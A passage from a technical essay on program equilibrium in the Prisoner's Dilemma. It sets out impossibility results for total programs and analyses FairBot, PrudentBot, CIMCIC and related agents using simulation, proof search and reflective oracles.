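Every run ends, so U is total and follows the rule against every program on the list. K_U contains U's text, which contains the list, so K_U is longer than any listed program and can't be on the list.

Barasz and colleagues object to lists of approved programs partly because all the reasoning about which programs to trust has to happen outside the program. This list is different because it can include defectors and U computes its own replies. But someone still has to make sure that every program on the list halts.

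The same method works for infinite classes if every member is total and U can check whether an opponent belongs to the class.

### Opponents with a time limit

If every opponent answers within T steps, then U can be the N-step copier from the first section, with N = T. Every opponent answers in time, so U never breaks the rule.

U's contrarian, K_U, is too slow to belong to the class. It runs U, which spends T steps simulating K_U, so K_U can't answer until more than T steps have passed. U is also outside the class, because it needs at least T steps to simulate T steps of another program, plus some time to rebuild its own text, so nobody could submit U if the game imposed the limit on both players.

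In a 2013 prisoner's dilemma contest, 21 programs could read each other's source code, and each had ten seconds to answer. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, a forum post by the organizer, AlexMennen, reports their scores. According to the discussion below the post, several programs simulated their opponents with a timer and defected if the simulation took too long.

One entry cooperated with CooperateBot and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting. Its author explained that an opponent that simulated it twice would exceed the time limit and score 0 instead of 1. Waiting didn't raise the entry's own score, which was 1 whether its opponent defected or ran out of time. The entry still had the highest average score when a participant repeated the tournament 100 times.

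### What to do when time runs out

The copier never runs out of time against opponents in its class, so what it would do if it ran out matters only outside the class, as when two copiers meet. Suppose one has a limit of 1,000 steps and the other 10,000.

1. The 1,000-step copier runs the 10,000-step copier, which runs the 1,000-step copier in turn. The 10,000-step copier can't answer until that inner run ends or its own limit is reached, and neither happens within 1,000 steps.
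2. The 1,000-step copier therefore runs out of time and takes its default action.
3. If simulating a program takes less than ten times as long as running it, the 10,000-step copier reaches this default action and copies it. Otherwise it also runs out of time and takes its own default action.

If both copiers have the same default, both play it, and each gets 1 if it is defection or 3 if it is cooperation. If the defaults differ and simulation is fast enough, both play the 1,000-step copier's default, because only the 10,000-step copier can finish simulating the other.

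Cooperation seems the better default except against a slow defector. The table shows how the 1,000-step copier does against three opponents. Each pair of letters gives the copier's action and then the opponent's, and bold marks a broken rule.

| Opponent | Timeout means defect | Timeout means cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-step copier with the same default | D, D | C, C |
| Waits 1,001 steps, then cooperates | **D, C** | C, C |
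| Waits 1,001 steps, then defects | D, D | **C, D** |

If the default is defection, this is the N-step copier, which has no exploiters. A version that cooperates by default defects only after a simulation has returned D, so it has no missed cooperators. Both versions are total, so the first must miss some cooperators and the second must have some exploiters.

One participant in the tournament discussion considered using different defaults for different tests. The planned program would defect if its opponent was slow against a simple defector, but might cooperate if the opponent was slow against a copying program, because that delay was understandable.

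### Programs with bounded loops

A programming language can also guarantee that every opponent answers, without setting a time limit. In a primitive recursive program, each loop's maximum number of repetitions is fixed before the loop starts, so every such program halts. The program can repeat an instruction once for every letter in the opponent's text, but it can't keep repeating it until an answer appears. The restriction still allows most ordinary calculations, including factorials and tests for prime numbers.

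No primitive recursive program follows the rule against all primitive recursive opponents. If U is primitive recursive, so is K_U, because K_U can rebuild its own text and run U on it using only bounded loops. U therefore breaks the rule against K_U, which is in the class.

A program with unbounded loops, here called the interpreter, can succeed. It first checks whether its opponent is written in the restricted language. If so, it runs the opponent on the interpreter's source code and copies the answer. Otherwise, it defects. The interpreter is total because the check always ends and every program that passes it halts.

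The interpreter can't be primitive recursive, since the class would then contain its contrarian. Its running time can't have a primitive recursive bound either, because any program with such a bound can be rewritten with bounded loops, which would make it primitive recursive. The interpreter can therefore run longer than its opponents are allowed to, just as the T-step copier needs more than T steps.

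If we add the interpreter to the language as a new command, every program in the language still halts. But players can then write the interpreter's contrarian in that language, so only an even stronger program can follow the rule against the enlarged class. The same thing happens after every such addition.

In the tournament discussion, someone asked whether limiting the language to primitive recursive programs would help. Another participant thought this was a bad idea because programs couldn't simulate arbitrary opponents. Such programs can't run every opponent to the end, but they can run any opponent for a fixed number of steps, since that needs only a bounded loop. With ten seconds per match, no program could have done more anyway.

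### Oracles

A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts on a given input. Suppose only U has one. U uses it to check whether X halts on U's source code. If X doesn't halt, U defects. If X halts, U runs X and copies its answer. U always halts, and it follows the rule against every ordinary program, including those that defect by running forever. FairBot also follows the rule against all of these programs, but it may have to search forever.

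The oracle no longer helps if opponents can use it too. If U always halts, its contrarian can run U by consulting the same oracle, so U still breaks the rule. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that a machine with a halting oracle can predict an ordinary program but can't, in general, predict another machine with the oracle. A stronger oracle would make those machines predictable, but the same problem would return once opponents had it too.

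Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes a similar pattern in the theory of prediction. The goal is a predictor that does nearly as well as every hypothesis in a large class. For the standard class, no program can compute the predictor's forecasts. A strong enough oracle makes those forecasts computable, but it also adds new hypotheses to the class, and the best predictor for the enlarged class is uncomputable even with that oracle. According to Kusum, this happens with any deterministic oracle.

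### Unequal power

In each successful case so far that uses more than a stored table of replies, U can run its opponents to the end, but none of them can do the same to U. Two programs can't run each other to the end before answering, because each would have to take longer than the other.

Exempting one player from the ban on programs that may run forever would create this inequality. That player could submit the copying program, which halts against every total opponent and follows the rule. The copying program's contrarian isn't total, so no opponent may submit it.

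Fallenstein and colleagues quote Binmore's remark that a universal machine can predict the other machines in a game but can't "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Their example is Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. If both players could predict each other perfectly, no pair of choices would be consistent. U and its contrarian K_U are in the same position, since U has to match K_U's choice and K_U has to differ from U's.

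Restricting the game to opponents that are easy to analyse doesn't solve the problem if U belongs to the same class. Modal agents are one such class, since a known procedure can work out the results of their matches. WaitFairBot is a modal agent, and FairBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with it.

Every modal agent also breaks the rule against some other modal agent. FairBot, for example, breaks it against the agent that cooperates with everybody if PA is consistent and defects otherwise. This agent cooperates because PA is consistent, but FairBot defects because PA can't prove its own consistency, and so can't prove that the agent cooperates.

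The general case follows from a fixed-point theorem that Barasz and colleagues use. For any modal agent X, there is a statement p that is true exactly if X defects against Y, where Y is the agent that cooperates with everybody if p is true and defects against everybody otherwise. Y is also modal, and it does the opposite of what X does against it.

### Equal players with random answers

Players of equal power can predict the probabilities of each other's actions if they use an oracle that is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle, which answers whether a program's probability of returning a given action is above some threshold. The program may use the same oracle. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer randomly, and each answer is independent of the others.

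A program can query an oracle about whether it will return 1 with probability above one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the program were more likely to return 1, the oracle would have to answer yes, and the program would return 0. If 0 were more likely, the oracle would have to answer no, and the program would return 1. The oracle can therefore be consistent only if it answers yes exactly half the time, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also concludes.

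A program U for the Prisoner's Dilemma can query this oracle on whether its opponent X cooperates with U with probability above one half, and cooperate if the answer is yes. Suppose X halts with probability 1 and cooperates with probability r.

- If r is above one half, U cooperates, and the two actions differ with probability 1 − r.
- If r is below one half, U defects, and the actions differ with probability r.
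- If r is exactly one half, the actions differ half the time, whatever the oracle answers.

U therefore always matches an opponent that is certain to cooperate or certain to defect. Its mismatch is never more than one half, even against opponents that use the same oracle. The worst case is a contrarian that queries the oracle about U and does the opposite. Both then independently cooperate half the time, and each gets an expected payoff of 2.

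U may cooperate or defect against its own copy, because both answers are consistent and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one U gives.

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that some reflective oracles are limit computable. This means that a program can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the right values, though there may be no way to tell when they have settled. The paper also shows that reflective oracles, unlike a halting oracle, can't be used to solve the halting problem, because their random answers hide too much information.

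### Recognizing which opponents belong

If the game guarantees that every opponent belongs to the class, U doesn't need to check membership. Without this guarantee, U has to avoid running an opponent that never halts. But no program can decide whether arbitrary code is total, and even a halting oracle for ordinary programs wouldn't be enough to decide it. No program can decide whether arbitrary code is constant, either.

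The class therefore needs a membership test that always ends. If the class is defined by a time limit, U can run the opponent for T steps and see whether it answers. If the class is the programs written in a primitive recursive language, U can check whether the opponent's text fits the language's grammar, because every program in the language halts. The grammar check excludes some harmless programs, such as a version of CooperateBot with an unbounded loop that happens to stop after one repetition.

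A participant in the tournament discussion suggested another method, in which programs come with proofs of claims about themselves and the contest's software checks the proofs. Players could then use an unrestricted language and attach a PA proof that their program always halts. U could check the proof, run the opponent and copy its answer. If PA is sound, U always halts. But PA can't prove this, because it could then also prove that U's contrarian always halts.

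Any test of this kind must exclude some total programs. If a test that always ends could accept exactly the total programs, U could apply it, run every program that passed, and follow the rule against all of them. U would then be total, but by the contrarian argument no total program can follow the rule against every total program.

A program that is safe within a class may also be exploitable outside it. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Modal agents can't distinguish JustBot from FairBot, because the two always take the same action, so no modal agent can exploit JustBot. But a program that compares texts can cooperate only with FairBot's exact source code. JustBot finds a proof that this program cooperates with FairBot, so it cooperates and gets 0.

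## What counts as a cooperative opponent, and what a missed one costs

The matching rule treats mutual defection as a success, although each player then gets only 1. A designer might therefore ask something else of U. There are three demands to keep apart:

- U cooperates with exactly the opponents that cooperate with it, which is the matching rule.
- U reaches mutual cooperation with every opponent that would return its cooperation.
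- U reaches mutual cooperation with every opponent with which at least one program could reach it.

CliqueBot fails all three. CooperateBot cooperates with everybody, so it meets the demand to return cooperation but fails the matching rule. The demand to return cooperation is therefore interesting only for a program that must also be unexploitable.

### What each error costs

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) studies a family of Prisoner's Dilemmas that includes the one used here. It splits each player's payoff into a part from their own move and a part from the other player's move. Cooperating adds 3 to the other player's payoff and nothing to one's own, while defecting adds 1 to one's own payoff and nothing to the other player's. These amounts determine the loss from each of the two errors.

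| Error | U's payoff | X's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| U misses a cooperator | 4 instead of 3 | 0 instead of 3 | 4 instead of 6 |
| U cooperates with an exploiter | 0 instead of 1 | 4 instead of 1 | 4 instead of 2 |

If the game happens only once, U earns an extra point when it misses a cooperator, and the opponent does worse. This is why DUPOC's total in the eight-program comparison fell when it recognized two more cooperators. U loses a point when it cooperates with an exploiter, although the sum of the payoffs rises.

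Neither error can occur in a program equilibrium between deterministic programs, because in both cases one player cooperates alone and gets 0, when submitting DefectBot would have gotten at least 1. A player whose cooperator is missed has therefore misjudged U or wanted something other than a high payoff. For example, if U is unexploitable, the bespoke contrarian K_U proves that U breaks the rule, but K_U gets 0 and U gets 4.

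### How the opponent responds

Whether an opponent X would return U's cooperation depends on what X would do if U acted differently. If X's action depends only on U's action, there are four possibilities, and the table gives U's payoff for each.

| X's response | U's payoff for cooperating | U's payoff for defecting | Outcomes in which the actions match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 4 | both cooperate |
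| Always defects | 0 | 1 | both defect |
| Copies U's action | 3 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |
| Reverses U's action | 0 | 4 | none |

U can either cooperate or defect against a copier without breaking the matching rule, and this is where its choice matters most to both players. If U defects, the copier defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 3. Two copies of the N-step copier each lose 2 points this way while still following the rule. U cannot follow the rule against a reverser, but it gets the highest payoff in the game by defecting.

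An owner who wants only a high payoff would have U cooperate with copiers and defect against everyone else, including opponents that always cooperate. The matching rule would have U cooperate with those opponents.

Whether K_U counts as an opponent that always cooperates or as a reverser depends on what we imagine changing. Suppose U defects against K_U, which then cooperates with every program. If U's owner had submitted a different program, K_U would still have cooperated, so the owner faces an opponent that always cooperates. But if U's code had returned C on K_U's text, K_U would have defected, which makes it a reverser.

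### Looking for consistent outcomes

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*, turn this kind of classification into a general method. They start with the idea of cooperating if the opponent's program behaves the same as one's own. No program can check this for every opponent, so they use a simpler language in which each strategy is a decision tree. Each branch has a condition, such as "the other player cooperates". Conditions can refer to any player's past, present or future actions, including one's own.

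An outcome is coherent if each action in it satisfies the condition that the player's own strategy sets for that action. Payoffs play no part in the definition. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma, the number of coherent outcomes can be anything from zero to four:

- If both players act unconditionally, there is exactly one.
- If both copy each other, there are two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection.
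- If one copies and the other reverses, there are none.
- If each cooperates on the condition that it cooperates itself, all four outcomes are coherent.

The method avoids CliqueBot's problem with comments, because two copiers have the same coherent outcomes however their conditions are worded. It also guarantees exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself, directly or through other decisions. Tit for tat meets this requirement because its decisions depend only on earlier rounds. Two copiers in a single round don't meet it, because each one's decision depends on the other's.

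Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is easy, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every case once there are many players and conditions.

Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several fixed points or none. This objection applies exactly when conditional cooperation is circular. Van der Hoek and colleagues had anticipated it, and they compare coherent outcomes to Nash equilibria, which are useful even though a game can have several or, if players can't randomize, none.

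The comparison is fair as a description of which outcomes are possible, but a program has to return one action, and a list of two outcomes doesn't determine which. Two plain copying programs never reach an action, while two FairBots cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem. Even with a method for choosing among coherent outcomes, U would have no correct action against a reverser.

### Cooperating with everyone who might cooperate

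The most ambitious demand is that U reach mutual cooperation with every opponent that can reach it with at least one program. This is impossible, for a reason unrelated to computation.

Let A and B be two CliqueBots that differ only by a comment. Each cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. No program's text can match both, so every program fails to reach mutual cooperation with at least one of them, even with a halting oracle or unlimited computing time. An opponent that cooperates with every program except a chosen one also makes that program fail, but its author has to know which program to exclude. The author of A and B doesn't need to know which program they will face.

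The demand still fails if we exclude opponents like CliqueBot, which react to their opponent's text, and allow only opponents that react to behaviour. Modal agents react to behaviour, since their actions depend only on what is provable about their opponents' actions. Barasz and colleagues show that if two modal agents ever act differently against a modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other.

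One example is TrollBot, which cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. TrollBot and CooperateBot cooperate with each other. FairBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against FairBot. To get TrollBot to cooperate, a program has to cooperate with DefectBot, which always defects. The program loses 1 point against DefectBot and gains 2 against TrollBot if the two then cooperate, so this raises its total score only if TrollBot is more than half as common as DefectBot.

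The demand is impossible to meet among modal agents too, because an agent can have the opposite requirement to TrollBot's. It cooperates with X if PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, proves that X defects against DefectBot. This agent and FairBot cooperate with each other. But no program can meet both this agent's requirement and TrollBot's, because it would have to both cooperate with DefectBot and defect against it.

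A weaker aim would be to find the best modal agent in some other sense. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles:

1. For any agent, there can be others that punish it for something it does well elsewhere, as TrollBot punishes programs for defecting against DefectBot.
2. Results against modal agents don't reveal every weakness. FairBot and JustBot get the same results against all of them, although only JustBot can be exploited.
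3. Each modal agent has limited power to predict its opponents, as the WaitFairBot family shows.

Barasz and colleagues list how to define the best agent as an open problem. They expect that programs like TrollBot and JustBot wouldn't arise naturally, but that CooperateBot, DefectBot and programs that respond to predictions would. Nobody has turned this expectation into a precise definition.

### Earlier results on rational players

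Since the 1980s, economists had studied a different requirement, that a program always choose the best reply to its opponent's action. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) suggested that players modelled as Turing machines could exchange their Gödel numbers, which are numerical codes for their programs, before the game. In the remark about universal machines quoted in the previous section, he explains why perfect prediction is a problem in this setting.

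Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine that receives all the relevant information as input can always play the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. The result still holds if all the machines are economic optimizers. Anderlini interprets it as a consequence of a more basic limit, that no procedure can always decide whether a player is rational.

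Canning reached a more hopeful conclusion by restricting the games as well as the opponents. When both players use rational algorithms, the case described in the second section, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Canning also showed that rational play is possible in many other domains (combinations of games and opposing algorithms). But each domain needs its own algorithm, and none is rational in all of them. Similarly, under the time limits and restricted languages of the previous section, U could follow the rule within a class, but a larger class required a new program.

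None of this prevents rational play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Defecting is the best reply to either action, so DefectBot always makes the best reply. The difficulty arises in games where the best reply depends on what the opponent does.

We can restate the matching rule as a best-reply problem. Suppose U's payoff is 1 if the two actions are equal and 0 if they differ. U's best reply is then always to match its opponent, so a program that always makes the best reply is the same as a universal conditional cooperator. No total program can do this, because it would fail against the contrarian K, which acts as its opponent in Matching Pennies.

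The restatement also shows why the default action assigned to programs that never answer matters. In any two-player game where player 1's default is a best reply to player 2's, player 1 can submit a program that runs the opponent's program and returns a best reply to its answer. If the opponent's program never answers, neither does player 1's, so both defaults apply and player 1 has still made a best reply. The copying program therefore follows the matching rule, since failing to answer counts as defection for both players.

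If the defaults differ, even programs that may run forever can't follow the rule. Suppose running forever counts as cooperation for U but as defection for its opponent. If U answers when it plays K, K returns the opposite action. If U runs forever, K does too, so U counts as cooperating and K as defecting. Their actions differ either way, so U breaks the rule.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, as the matching rule requires, and gets 3 where it could have gotten 4. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake and propose PrudentBot, which cooperates with X only if two conditions hold:

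- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot.

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable, provided that PA is sound. The second excludes CooperateBot, which cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot and deliberately breaks the matching rule. It still cooperates with FairBot:

1. PA proves that DefectBot defects against FairBot. If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, so it can prove this. FairBot therefore meets PrudentBot's second condition.
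2. PA can verify the proof in step 1. It therefore proves that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if there is a PA proof that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot.
3. By FairBot's definition, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot if there is a PA proof that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot.
4. These are the same two implications as for a pair of FairBots with different source code, so by Löb's theorem both programs cooperate.

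Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason. They wouldn't if PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, because PA can't prove that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. To prove that, PA would have to rule out a PA proof that DefectBot cooperates, which it can't do. Using a stronger system than PA+1 for the second condition lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents. PrudentBot remains unexploitable because the first condition stays the same.

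Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent must consider how its opponent treats a third program, as PrudentBot does, if it is to cooperate provably with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent X considers only what it can prove about its opponent's action against X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves the same about CooperateBot, so X can't tell the two apart and cooperates with both.

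### Is it a fault to cooperate with CooperateBot?

The simplest argument for PrudentBot is that it earns the extra point. Binmore held that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". He compared players without this capacity to a bridge expert who usually loses and blames the other players for not playing correctly. But Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore also considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational, so his standard favours DefectBot over both FairBot and PrudentBot.

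Barasz and colleagues acknowledge the objection that cooperating with programs that trust blindly might be a virtue. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), which presents a shorter version of their argument, also grants that one might see "no great fault" in such cooperation. Both papers answer that the objection treats programs too much like people, and give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out.

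The virus could mutate and make its host much sicker, which would give it a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't mutate this way. With suitable payoffs, the host is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot. Yet nobody would feel obliged to infect their friends to repay the virus. Barasz and colleagues add that negotiating with the virus might make sense if it could predict its host's behaviour and mutate accordingly.

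The example shows that unconditional cooperation doesn't always deserve a reward, but a virus has no owner who loses 3 points. Barasz and colleagues reply that someone who cared enough about viruses would have different payoffs, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used here, caring enough means valuing the other player's payoff more than a third as much as one's own, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. But a player who cared that much would also cooperate with DefectBot. General concern for the other player therefore doesn't justify FairBot's policy, which requires special concern for those who cooperate.

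Defecting against CooperateBot also gives owners a reason to submit programs that can defend themselves. Owners who expect to play FairBot get 3 by submitting either CooperateBot or FairBot, so they have no reason to prefer FairBot. Against PrudentBot, CooperateBot gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. Unconditional cooperation is also unstable, because anyone who plays against CooperateBot can get 4 by submitting DefectBot. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* finds the same problem in a game where programs see only a number that measures how different they are. With a natural measure of difference, policies that always cooperate can't form a cooperative equilibrium in that game.

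A counterargument is that PrudentBot can lose the cooperation of other programs by defecting against CooperateBot. TitForTatBot, from the eight-program comparison, treats its opponent as its opponent treats CooperateBot. A modal version of it cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot. This version cooperates with FairBot, which can prove that it will and so cooperates in return. It defects against PrudentBot, which then defects too.

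| Opponent | FairBot's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 |
| TrollBot | 1 | 1 |
| TitForTatBot, modal version | 3 | 1 |

PrudentBot gains 1 point against CooperateBot and loses 2 against TitForTatBot, so among these six opponents it does better on average only if CooperateBot is more than twice as common as TitForTatBot. Barasz and colleagues remark that some programs are unlikely to arise naturally. This is less convincing for TitForTatBot than for TrollBot, because a designer might well want to reward programs that cooperate with harmless opponents.

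PrudentBot's test can also exclude opponents that are not pushovers. Suppose a program cooperates with DefectBot's exact text and otherwise acts like FairBot. It would return PrudentBot's cooperation, but it fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects. The other program then finds no proof that PrudentBot cooperates, so it defects too, and each gets 1. FairBot and this program would cooperate and get 3 each.

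## Several cooperation schemes in one program

Exact-code matching, simulation and proof search miss different cooperators, so a designer might put all three into one program and have it cooperate if the opponent passes any of them. Call this program M:

```
M(opponent):
    me = M's own source code
    if opponent = me: return C
    if opponent returns C on me within N steps: return C
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows "opponent returns C on me": return C
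    return D
```

M recognizes more cooperators than any one of its tests does alone. The results in the table hold if k and N are both large, say a million, and a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, as in the system of Duclaux and colleagues. The last column gives M's action and then the opponent's, and bold marks a broken rule.

| Opponent | Exact match | Simulation | Proof search | Actions |
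|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of M | pass | pass | pass | C, C |
| CooperateBot with more than k symbols of unused instructions | fail | pass | fail | C, C |
| Counts to 10^100, then cooperates | fail | fail | pass | C, C |
| The same counter with more than k symbols of unused instructions | fail | fail | fail | **D, C** |
| DefectBot | fail | fail | fail | D, D |
| K_M, the contrarian of M | fail | fail | fail | **D, C** |

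A copy of M passes every test because it finds the exact match on its third line and immediately returns C. Without this check, the simulation of a copy would run out of time, and the proof search would succeed only if k were above the threshold in the bounded version of Löb's theorem.

Each of M's tests halts, so M is total and has a contrarian, K_M. K_M contains M's text and is longer than M, so the two texts don't match. K_M is also still running M when the N steps run out, and the proof search fails for the same reason DUPOC's fails against its own contrarian. M therefore defects against K_M, and K_M cooperates with everybody, including M.

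The contrarian argument doesn't depend on these details, because it uses only the fact that M halts. Adding any finite number of tests produces another program that always halts, with its own contrarian. The argument doesn't cover an endless list of tests, such as FairBot's search through proofs of every length.

### Sound and unsound tests

A test is sound for M if every opponent that passes it cooperates with M. All three of M's tests are sound when the opponents are deterministic and the proof system proves only true statements. M returns C only after an opponent has passed a test, so it has no exploiters. Its only errors are failures to cooperate with programs that cooperate with it, and because M is total, it makes at least one.

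A single unsound test would make the whole program exploitable. By definition, some opponent passes that test and defects anyway, and M cooperates with it regardless of the other tests. Adding sound tests doesn't help, because each one only adds another way for an opponent to get M to cooperate.

A designer can make this mistake by borrowing a test from another program. Suppose the designer copies DUPOC's proof search into M but forgets to change the sentence "opponent returns C on DUPOC". The test is sound for DUPOC, but in M it can be passed by an opponent that cooperates only with DUPOC's exact text and so defects against M. JustBot has the same weakness because it looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with FairBot.

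Random choices make the simulation test unsound too. An opponent that decides by a fair coin toss passes the test half the time, then tosses again in the match, so it exploits M in a quarter of all matches. The proof search stays sound if it requires a proof that the opponent cooperates whatever its random draws. Critch and colleagues consider a milder test, in which a program looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q. If q is at least one half and the proof limit is high enough, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their draws are independent. With q = 0.9, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.81.

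If a program instead requires its opponent to pass every test, one sound test is enough to protect it. PrudentBot does this with two tests.

PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Adding PrudentBot's pair of conditions to M as one more way to pass wouldn't make M do the same, because CooperateBot would still pass the tests M already has. The addition would also be redundant, since any opponent that met both conditions would already have passed a proof search with the same limit.

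### How a new test can lose a partner

Adding a sound test to a program never makes it defect against an opponent whose own behaviour stays the same. But the new test changes the program's source code, which may change how the opponent behaves.

Suppose two owners have both submitted CliqueBot, and one of them adds a proof search to their copy. The extended CliqueBot cooperates with exact copies of itself and with any opponent it can prove cooperates with it.

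1. The original compares the two texts, finds that they differ, and defects.
2. The extended version also finds no match, so it searches for a proof that the original cooperates with it.
3. The original defects, so a sound proof system has no such proof. The extended version defects too.

Each owner now gets 1, down from 3. The next table compares the two versions against six opponents, with a high proof limit for DUPOC and the extended version.

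| Opponent | Original's payoff | Extended version's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Original CliqueBot | 3 | 1 |
| Extended CliqueBot | 1 | 3 |
| DUPOC | 1 | 3 |
| CooperateBot | 4 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot with a changed comment | 1 | 1 |

The extension gains DUPOC as a partner but loses the original CliqueBot. If everyone else still uses the original, the first owner to extend it loses 2 points in every match.

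Adding a test to a program can also lose it partners that rely on proofs. A proof that the old program cooperates doesn't apply to the new one, so the opponent has to find another proof, for a sentence that contains the new program's longer text. DUPOC(k) can name only finitely many programs within k symbols, so if a designer keeps adding tests, it will eventually defect against the result, whatever those tests do.

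Critch's version of the search, which allows longer proofs for longer opponents, avoids this. A program with such a search still cooperates whenever it finds a proof, whatever other tests are added, so his theorem on mutual cooperation still applies if the base limits are high enough.

Some opponents need a proof that the program defects against a third party, and adding tests to the program makes this harder to prove. An opponent can prove that the original CliqueBot defects against DefectBot just by showing that their texts differ. For the extended version, the opponent must also prove that a search for proofs fails, and that proof may not fit within the opponent's own limit.

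The order of the tests can also matter because it affects how long M takes to answer, even when the answer is the same. Suppose an opponent runs M against CooperateBot for a million steps and cooperates if M returns C in that time. M simulates CooperateBot before it searches for proofs, so it answers quickly and the opponent cooperates. If the proof search came first, M would have to check an astronomical number of texts before answering. The opponent would run out of time and defect, so M would defect too.

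A better search order would reduce this delay. Critch and colleagues point out that if two copies of DUPOC try the right proof first, both finish in a tiny fraction of a second.

An added test can also make opponents that ignore a program's text and running time stop cooperating with it. If the old and new versions are modal agents that act differently against some modal opponent, the result of Barasz and colleagues implies that another modal agent cooperates with the old version and defects against the new one. A test that doesn't change the program's behavior against modal agents avoids this, but gains no partners among them.

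### CIMCIC

Programs that use different schemes can sometimes cooperate without anyone combining their tests. Oesterheld showed this for DUPOC, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot and a program called CIMCIC. Critch and colleagues introduced CIMCIC, whose name stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent":

```
CIMCIC(k)(opponent):
    me = CIMCIC(k)'s own source code
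    for each text p of at most k symbols:
        if p is a proof of "if me returns C on opponent,
                            then opponent returns C on me": return C
    return D
```

To cooperate, DUPOC has to prove that its opponent cooperates, while CIMCIC only has to prove that its opponent cooperates if CIMCIC does. This weaker requirement still keeps CIMCIC from cooperating with a defector. If CIMCIC cooperates, it has proved the implication and made its condition true, so the opponent cooperates too.

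CIMCIC cannot meet the requirement by proving that it will defect, even though an implication is true when its condition is false. If the resulting proof of the implication fitted within the limit, CIMCIC would cooperate, so the proof that it defects would be wrong, and a sound system has no proofs of false statements.

Critch and colleagues proved that two copies of CIMCIC cooperate when k is large, even though each first needs a proof that its own cooperation would be returned. A short proof that both cooperate can be extended by a few lines to prove that either copy's cooperation implies the other's, and finding this longer proof makes both cooperate. The bounded version of Löb's theorem then guarantees that a short enough proof exists. The same argument works for CIMCIC against DUPOC, because a proof that both cooperate also gives DUPOC the proof it needs.

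### Four programs that cooperate in every pairing

Oesterheld had to adjust PrudentBot before including it, because the original version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. The adjusted PrudentBot requires a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ, a threshold its owner chooses.

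By Oesterheld's theorem, if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, any two of the four programs cooperate with each other, and so do two copies of any one of them. Each of these ten pairings is also a program equilibrium. No opponent can average more than 3 against any of the four programs, so neither owner can gain by switching programs.

The proof for DUPOC against the ε-grounded FairBot resembles the earlier one for FairBot against the copying program. Let φ be the sentence "the ε-grounded FairBot returns C on DUPOC's source code".

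1. If φ is provable, DUPOC has the proof it requires and cooperates. PA can verify this from DUPOC's definition.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does the ε-grounded FairBot. It either cooperates outright or runs DUPOC and copies the result, which is C. PA can verify this too.
3. Together, these steps show in PA that if φ is provable, then φ is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
5. DUPOC therefore cooperates, and by step 2 the ε-grounded FairBot does as well.

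CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem against the ε-grounded FairBot, because when CIMCIC replaces DUPOC, step 2 is already the implication that CIMCIC has to prove.

PA has no built-in notion of probability, but the proofs use very little probability. Oesterheld treats a random program as an ordinary program that reads an endless random sequence of zeros and ones. If ε is 1/8, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright when the first three digits are all 0, and otherwise runs its opponent. Step 2 only has to cover these two cases. For PrudentBot, a proof in PA+1 can go through the eight possibilities for the first three digits. The ε-grounded FairBot defects against DefectBot in seven of them, so it passes if θ is 0.75, which requires defection in at least six.

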